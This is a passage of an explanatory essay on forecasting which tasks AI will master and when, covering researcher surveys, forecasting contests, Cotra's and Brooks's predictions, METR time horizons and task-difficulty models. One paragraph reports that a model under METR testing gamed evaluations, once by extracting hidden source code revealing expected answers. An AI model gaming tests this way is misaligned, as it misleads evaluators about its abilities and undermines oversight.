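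The 2023 survey had more responses and came after seven more years of progress, but its ranking was still wrong. The researchers still expected AI to manage laundry before the Putnam, though they now expected both within ten years. They gave only six tasks less than an even chance of being achieved by 2033, including wiring a new house, writing a publishable machine-learning paper, proving top theorems and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics.

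The house wiring forecast still looks sensible, since the job requires the kind of handling that is hard for robots. But the researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey.

Katja Grace wrote in *AI Impacts' FAQ* that the group had run another survey in 2024, with results still to come in October 2025. A more recent survey has drawn attention for its policy questions. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers who answered it favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This response reflects how they view the risks but doesn't indicate which tasks they expect AI to master next.

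### All tasks and all occupations

In the surveys, researchers also estimated when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task and, in a separate question, at every occupation. The table gives the years by which the researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

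In 2023, the date AI researchers forecast for machines being able to do every job was 69 years later than the date they forecast for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The job date should be no later than the task date, or at most slightly later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only in the question about tasks were people told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

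The gap was even larger in some of the 2016 answers. Respondents asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. Those asked for a number of years gave a median of 40 for all tasks but 50 for the job of AI researcher, so they expected machines to outperform people at every task, including AI research, ten years before machines could do an AI researcher's job.

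Forecasts in 2023 still depended on how the question about dates was phrased. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance expected machines to match humans at all tasks in 17 years, while those asked for the chances by fixed years expected it in 34. The survey had nearly eight times as many respondents as in 2016, which made the averages more precise but could not show which phrasing produced more accurate forecasts.

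The survey mixes tasks with occupations, which limits comparisons between its items. AI Impacts cautioned readers of the 2016 results against concluding that AI research is harder to automate than mathematical research because its forecast date was later. The mathematics item was a narrow task, while the AI item was a whole occupation, and respondents gave later dates when asked about occupations.

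## Forecasting contests and dated lists of tasks

Most dates in the researcher surveys are still too far ahead to check. Forecasting contests cover shorter periods, often one to three years, after which the organizers score the answers. Other forecasters publish dated lists of tasks and grade themselves. Many of them give their reasons, so readers can compare people who extended a trend in past scores with people who judged how hard a task looked.

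### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. The 169 participants were either experts on one of these threats or superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

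Four of the answers came from tests of AI. A summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
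| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts did better on all four tests, but all four results came from improvements in language models, so anyone who expected those improvements would have scored better on every question.

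The participants were too optimistic about clean energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because the questions also covered weapons and energy. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that never happened or quantities that change slowly.

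Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a smaller comparison on AI alone. Forecasters he commissioned in 2021 expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. He then published his own forecasts for June 2023, based on past trends and a list of likely improvements, such as larger models (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Both results that June fell near the middle of his predicted ranges. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well.

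Forecasters on Hypermind, the platform Steinhardt had used in 2021, greatly underestimated MMLU performance for the second year in a row. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although he had pointed out that combining two existing systems should already give about 74%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the comparison as evidence on which kinds of forecaster are best calibrated, but the comparison is based on two questions.

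### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Test | Kind of task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
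|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

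Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five tests, 81% of those ranges contained it, so they were very well calibrated.

The FrontierMath forecast in the table looks near-perfect because it combines forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast before that announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median after it was about 10% above.

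The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Based on explanations from a few dozen participants, Epoch AI suggests that many said the test looked hard without extending the existing trend or showing how its difficulty led to their forecast. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at cyberattacks would bring more scrutiny. This second reason concerns what companies report rather than what AI can do, so difficulty explains only part of the error.

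A model can do many OSWorld tasks by typing commands, without looking at the screen. Cautious forecasters had argued that using a desktop requires a model to interpret images, which language models did poorly. They judged the tasks by how a person would do them, which is the problem Susskind identified in the routine framework.

Basing forecasts on problem difficulty can also make them too high. The analyst who wrote up the survey had thought a FrontierMath score of 75% was reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. But these levels did not cleanly separate the problems AI could solve from those it could not, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

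The four tests scored in percentages allow a rough check of whether forecasters knew where progress would be fastest. If gains are measured from the starting scores in the table, forecasters expected Cybench to gain the least, but it gained almost the most, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains is 0. If o3's scores are used as the starting point for FrontierMath and SWE-bench instead, the correlation is 0.8. With so few tests, the result depends on which starting scores are used.

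The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models:

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

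The three forecasts that can be scored have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the chemical and biological category. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many participants argued that the first would be hard, and Epoch AI knows of no model that has done it. But these participants also doubted that models would help novices much, and the level rose because a model met the second condition.

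### Cotra's pairs of tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, finished third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she listed ten tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five fields she picked one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored them in another post on the blog on August 13.

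| Field | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Planning events | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
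| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Arguably done |

AI did the easier task first in game play and probably in game design. In event planning and video, it had not clearly done either task. The mathematics pair is ambiguous. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the July olympiad, and around the same time AI agents settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs. But some readers doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra considered her forecast beaten "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

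No pair clearly came out in the wrong order, but this was an easy test because a system that can make a convincing ten-minute film can almost certainly make a coherent four-minute one. Cotra also later thought that she had set the two video tasks too close together.

Comparing fields is more informative. In January she thought AI was about four times as likely to organize the birthday party as to produce the publishable paper. By August AI was doing research mathematics, but she knew of no case of it organizing a party from start to finish. Organizing a party seems to consist of things AI can already do, such as writing invitations, tracking replies and ordering food. She suspected an agent might manage it, but with more preparation and expense than a child's party is worth, so the lack of an example doesn't show that the task is infeasible. The wedding is a clearer test, because companies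 have a strong reason to sell such a service. She expected agents' poor reliability and judgment to cause serious trouble in a project of that size.

Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She cautioned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

### Brooks on robots and deployment

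Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, has kept one of the longest public records of dated predictions. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic". He updated them that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

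| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this, but remote staff assist the cars |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Five cities in 2025, with ten expected by the end of 2026 |
| Robots that carry a package from a vehicle into a house | 2025 in a lab, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |
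| Robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Conversational agents with long-term context | 2023 in a lab, 2025 in use | Fluent, but without adequate memory |

A "no earlier than" date is a boundary claim that expires on that date. It is easy to get right, since it counts as correct whether the event happens a day after the date or never. None of the robot tasks has been done yet, so even a forecast of "no earlier than 2100" for all of them would have been correct so far.

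Brooks's dates look better when compared with those of his rivals. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. By the end of 2025, the target dates for eighteen of them had passed, and by his count none of the eighteen had come true.

That count depends on what "driverless" means. Brooks does not accept Waymo's cars as driverless, because remote workers sometimes give them instructions. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for remote help at dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections. But if "driverless" means nobody is at the wheel, his 2032 date was about eight years too late.

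He says his predictions are about the speed of research, hype and large-scale deployment, so a robot may be feasible years before he would count it. For robots he also argues from difficulty, writing that "What is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots." But he argued from a trend when he marked two robot predictions for 2028 as correct 18 months early, saying he had seen no real progress in eight years.

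His list has much less on the areas where AI has moved fastest. He expected a "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027 but did not know it would be language models. He made no predictions about mathematics or programming.

### Todd's review of 18 months

By October 2026, AI had progressed faster than most forecasters had predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

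In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI Digest's readers had expected a higher score by the end of 2025. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Both of Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's.

Research mathematics surprised people even more. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than two years later, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having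 new insights, an argument from difficulty that failed.

His other errors came from how he extended trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. A score that rises from 5% to 10% in a year will reach 20% two years later if it keeps gaining five points a year, but 40% if it keeps doubling.

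Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

### Extending a trend or judging difficulty

A test's apparent difficulty was a poor reason for a low forecast when scores on it were already rising. The Cybench and OSWorld forecasts are the best examples. In 2023 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor predicted that AI might solve a certain word puzzle by 2025, but probably not a similar task that was easy for people. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction false and comments that Taylor had underestimated language models.

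Forecasters also made errors when they extended trends. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take people. In January 2026 Cotra extended the trend to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her forecast to 24. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already looked much too low, although the measurement was very uncertain. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed that spring expected the task length at an 80% success rate to reach about three and a half hours by December, but a model passed three hours before the survey closed. Some participants in the 2025 survey instead forecast SWE-bench scores that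 were too high, because they assumed the scores would keep climbing steeply, as scores often do once they begin to rise.

The evidence that trend forecasters did better overall is weak. None of these contests assigned people to one method or the other, and most forecasters gave no reasons or mixed the two methods. Trend forecasters may also have done better because they follow AI more closely. Nearly all the evidence comes from a few years of unusually fast progress, when almost any method that produced higher forecasts would have scored well. Brooks's pessimistic predictions about robots did well over the same years, in a field where progress was slow.

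For birthday parties and weddings, Cotra had no past scores to extend and had to judge the tasks from their descriptions.

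## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

Forecasters can measure the difficulty of a computer task by timing how long a skilled person needs to do it, rather than judging it from a description. METR, the testing organization where Cotra works, turned this into a scale in 2025. Used as a taxonomy, the scale implies that the longer a task takes people, the later AI will master it. Forecasters can also use it to estimate dates, because the length of task that AI can manage has grown at a fairly steady rate.

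### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. These five show the range:

| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
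| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for 30 times |

The measurement has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. METR gathered more than 800 attempts, and its researchers estimated the times for 21 other tasks.
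2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

log-odds of success = β × (log *h* − log *t*)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 50%. Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and the fit finds *h* and the steepness of the curve, β. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, so *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. This length is measured in human working time, and models usually finish faster.

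GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same pace.

### Faster doubling, less certain horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so progress looked faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In November it published results on a different set with much longer tasks.

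| Models | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original 170 | 207 days |
| Since 2023 | Original 170 | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Revised 228 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | Revised 228 | 89 days |
| Recent models, November 2026 | New, longer set | About 110 days |

The last figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If task length had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached only about 12 hours by November 2026. Doubling every four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned as a possible pace for 2024, would have given about 49 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but the long-run trend underestimated progress, as did most forecasts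 from the same period.

Horizons for the newest models are much less certain than the trend, because there are few long tasks to test them on. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour horizon measured in February. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours on this task set were unreliable.

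How evaluators score cheating can affect a model's time horizon even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if such attempts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger engineers worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

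### Ordering tasks within software

In the original study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. That is a strong relationship, but the tasks ranged from seconds to many hours. Most people could guess that picking out a file name is easier for a machine than a day's programming, whereas tasks of similar length are harder to rank.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models, then compared it with the time humans take to do them. Longer tasks were harder overall, but length and difficulty were almost unrelated among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both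 horizons grew tenfold.

A model can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third.

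The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to the work a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

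Something other than length must also make tasks hard. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they improved at about the same rate on more and less messy tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November tests, which included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

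Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also found a gap when he compared his estimates of horizons on METR's scale, at an 80% success rate, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. The METR-scale estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap may come from whose working time was measured, since employees who know a project work faster than contractors.

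### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, applied the same idea to a much wider range of work. They used GPT-4 to select O*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which excluded mostly physical work. GPT-5 then turned the tasks into short, realistic assignments that contained all the necessary information. An assignment could require a written plan, for example, but not opening files or talking to colleagues.

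The data cover 6,648 O*NET tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long each assignment would take a person, nearly always after seeing AI output. They gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. Sixty percent of answers scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept them without edits. Only 27% scored 9, meaning that they were better than an average worker's answer.

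The fitted curve for acceptable answers is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time).

The units can be checked against the median task, which takes 2.75 hours. With time in minutes the equation gives 60% for that task, which matches the overall success rate, while hours would give 71%. In minutes, the calculation for two other lengths is:

| Task | log₁₀(minutes) | Log-odds | Chance of success |
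|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.78 | 0.54 | 63% |
| Ten hours | 2.78 | 0.27 | 57% |

A task ten times as long was only about six percentage points less likely to get an acceptable answer. The slope was −0.27, compared with −1.08 when Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data. With the steeper slope, a model with a 63% chance of success on a one-hour task would have a 37% chance on a ten-hour task.

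### Why one curve is steep and the other flat

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. METR's set includes tasks that take a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed its slope to −0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues consider an error that large implausible, although familiarity with a project changed times by that much in METR's data. Fitting each model separately did not produce steep curves either.

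They think the difference more likely comes from the tasks. METR's tasks have definite right answers, and one bug can make a whole program fail, but a worker judging a memo or a lesson plan can accept it despite a weak paragraph.

Subject matter alone doesn't explain it, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in their own data was only −0.29. The task format probably matters too. If a person would spend most of a ten-hour task finding information, a model that is given the information has a much shorter task. Models were also told to keep their answers under 700 words, so none had to write anything like a long program.

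The slope varied between the 22 job families that O*NET uses to group occupations:

| Job family | Average task (hours) | Success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 | 55.1% | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 | 68.4% | −0.04 |
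| Legal | 10.1 | 49.8% | 0.07 |

In 11 families, including the last two in the table, the slope was indistinguishable from zero. Mertens and colleagues suggest that slopes are steeper where longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another. This is plausible for engineering, where an early error can spoil later calculations, but their data do not test it because they inferred the dependence from the slopes instead of counting steps. Some families also had few ratings, which makes their slopes uncertain.

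### Sudden or gradual gains

A steep curve implies that models go quickly from almost always failing at tasks of a given length to almost always succeeding, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. A flat curve implies that success rates rise slowly on tasks of every length at once, which they call a rising tide. They found that newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models gained mostly on short ones.

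The same doubling time therefore implies a larger gain in success rate on METR's curve than on the flatter one. Doubling a model's horizon raises its log-odds of success on any task by the slope times log₁₀(2), which is about 0.30. With METR's slope, that raises a 50% chance of success to 58%, and with the flat slope, only to 52%. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task models could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates, yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that pace continues, models would give acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues regard as an upper bound.

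Workers who do the kinds of writing and planning in this study would therefore see AI improve over several years. Programmers with tasks like METR's would have less warning. Both groups could be surprised by a model that gains the ability to use new tools or open files, since it might then do tasks the survey left out.

An older dispute concerned model size rather than task length. According to Mertens and colleagues, researchers reported in 2022 that some abilities appeared abruptly as models grew and were hard to predict from smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come partly from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten digits of an answer are right. If accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A forecaster who tracks accuracy per digit can see steady improvement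 long before the score rises much, although the ability still arrives suddenly for someone who needs the whole answer.

### Do longer tasks fail because errors add up?

Task lengths can also be used to test LeCun's argument that a fixed chance of error at each step makes long tasks hopeless. If the number of steps is proportional to the time a human needs, the success rate should halve each time that time increases by a certain fixed amount. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that METR's data may fit this pattern.

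Under a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. METR found it to be only a sixth to a quarter. Its curves therefore fall somewhat more gradually than they would under a constant error rate. Mertens and colleagues' result differs much more from the constant-rate prediction. If a model has a 63% chance of success on a one-hour task, that rate implies a chance of 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%, on a task ten times as long, but the fitted figure is 57%.

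If failures came from random slips, a model attempting the same task several times would often get mixed results. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on human time, about 60% of sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Some tasks evidently require something a particular model cannot do, so attempting them again does not help much.

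Models have also become better at recovering from errors. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in two. However, o1 gave up too early in half of its failures.

The data rule out a single error rate for every step of every task, but errors may still add up within some tasks. If the error rate differs from task to task, the average curve will be flatter than the curve for any one task.

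### Inferring human time from AI results

Timing people is expensive, especially on tasks that take days. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoided most of this cost by estimating a task's human time from which AI models can do it. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together. The chance that a model succeeds is

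probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

These difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues compared them with the human times of METR's tasks. Difficulty rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time, and a straight line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about 11.5 hours. They used this conversion to estimate human times for other tests, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and found that the length of task AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every six months.

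This supports METR's trend but is not fully independent evidence, because the conversion relies on METR's times. It also assumes the same conversion holds for other kinds of work. BRIDGE also provides little information about a task before AI can do it. Liu and colleagues left out Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because they could not estimate the tasks' difficulty reliably.

### Comparing different fields

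Within software, human time is useful for separating tasks of minutes from tasks of days, but it helps little in predicting which of two short tasks AI will master first. Across fields, it works unevenly. In Mertens and colleagues' 22 job families, average task length and model failure rate have a rank correlation of about 0.65. That is a fairly good match, but success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points across the families, and construction is a clear exception. Its text tasks took longer on average than legal ones, yet models succeeded at them far more often.

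Human working time matches difficulty for AI much less well when tasks require seeing or moving. METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If both double every four months, the gap is a delay of roughly two years. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen, compared with about two hours for software. On video-understanding tests, METR found that human time was a poor guide to which tasks AI could do.

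Human time has one practical advantage over BRIDGE, since people can time a task before any machine has attempted it. But there is no human time for a problem that nobody has solved, such as a famous conjecture. Ranking tasks by human time can also lead to the same mistake that AI researchers made in 2016, when they expected machines to fold laundry before solving Putnam problems. Folding a shirt takes a person less than a minute, while the Putnam allows students an average of half an hour for each problem.

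## Predicting difficulty from the text of a task

Researchers can't measure how long people take to solve a problem that no one has solved, but they can try to estimate its difficulty from its description. To test how well this works, they have recently taken tasks that AI systems had already attempted, hidden the results, and tried to predict from the text which tasks were hard for the systems. They can check these predictions immediately, whereas a forecast about laundry or the Putnam takes years to check.

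### The Rasch model

These tests need a measure of how hard each task really was. A raw success rate can mislead, because a task that only weak systems have attempted will look harder than it is. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for use with school tests, corrects for this. The formula is the one that Liu and colleagues used for BRIDGE, with *a* fixed at 1 for every task, so the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability θ and difficulty β:

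probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

Here are the chances for two invented AI systems on three tasks:

| Task difficulty | Stronger system (θ = 1) | Weaker system (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% |

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. Only the gaps between abilities and difficulties affect the model's predictions, so researchers fix the scale by setting the average ability to zero. The order of difficulty is the same for both systems in the table, and the Rasch model assumes that it is the same for every system.

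### Results on 17 benchmarks

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted the Rasch model to the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The tasks included programming, mathematics, web browsing, cybersecurity and office work. Each agent was a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and run commands.

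They then tried to predict the difficulties without running any agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task's description, along with an account of the environment and the available actions, and wrote out its reasoning. From this material they computed several kinds of features:

- The length of the text.
- An embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the reasoning.
- Entropy, which measures how unsure a smaller language model is about each next token of the reasoning. It is the sum of −*p* ln(*p*) over the possible tokens, where *p* is a token's probability. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0, and if four are equally likely, it is 1.39.

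The full feature set also included entropies from four more models, the disagreements among all five, and facts about the benchmark and the structure of the text. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty.

| Features | Similar tasks in the training data | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
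| Full set | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Krsteski and Meyer measured each task's difficulty relative to the rest of its benchmark, so predicting that one benchmark is harder than another did not improve the predictor's score.

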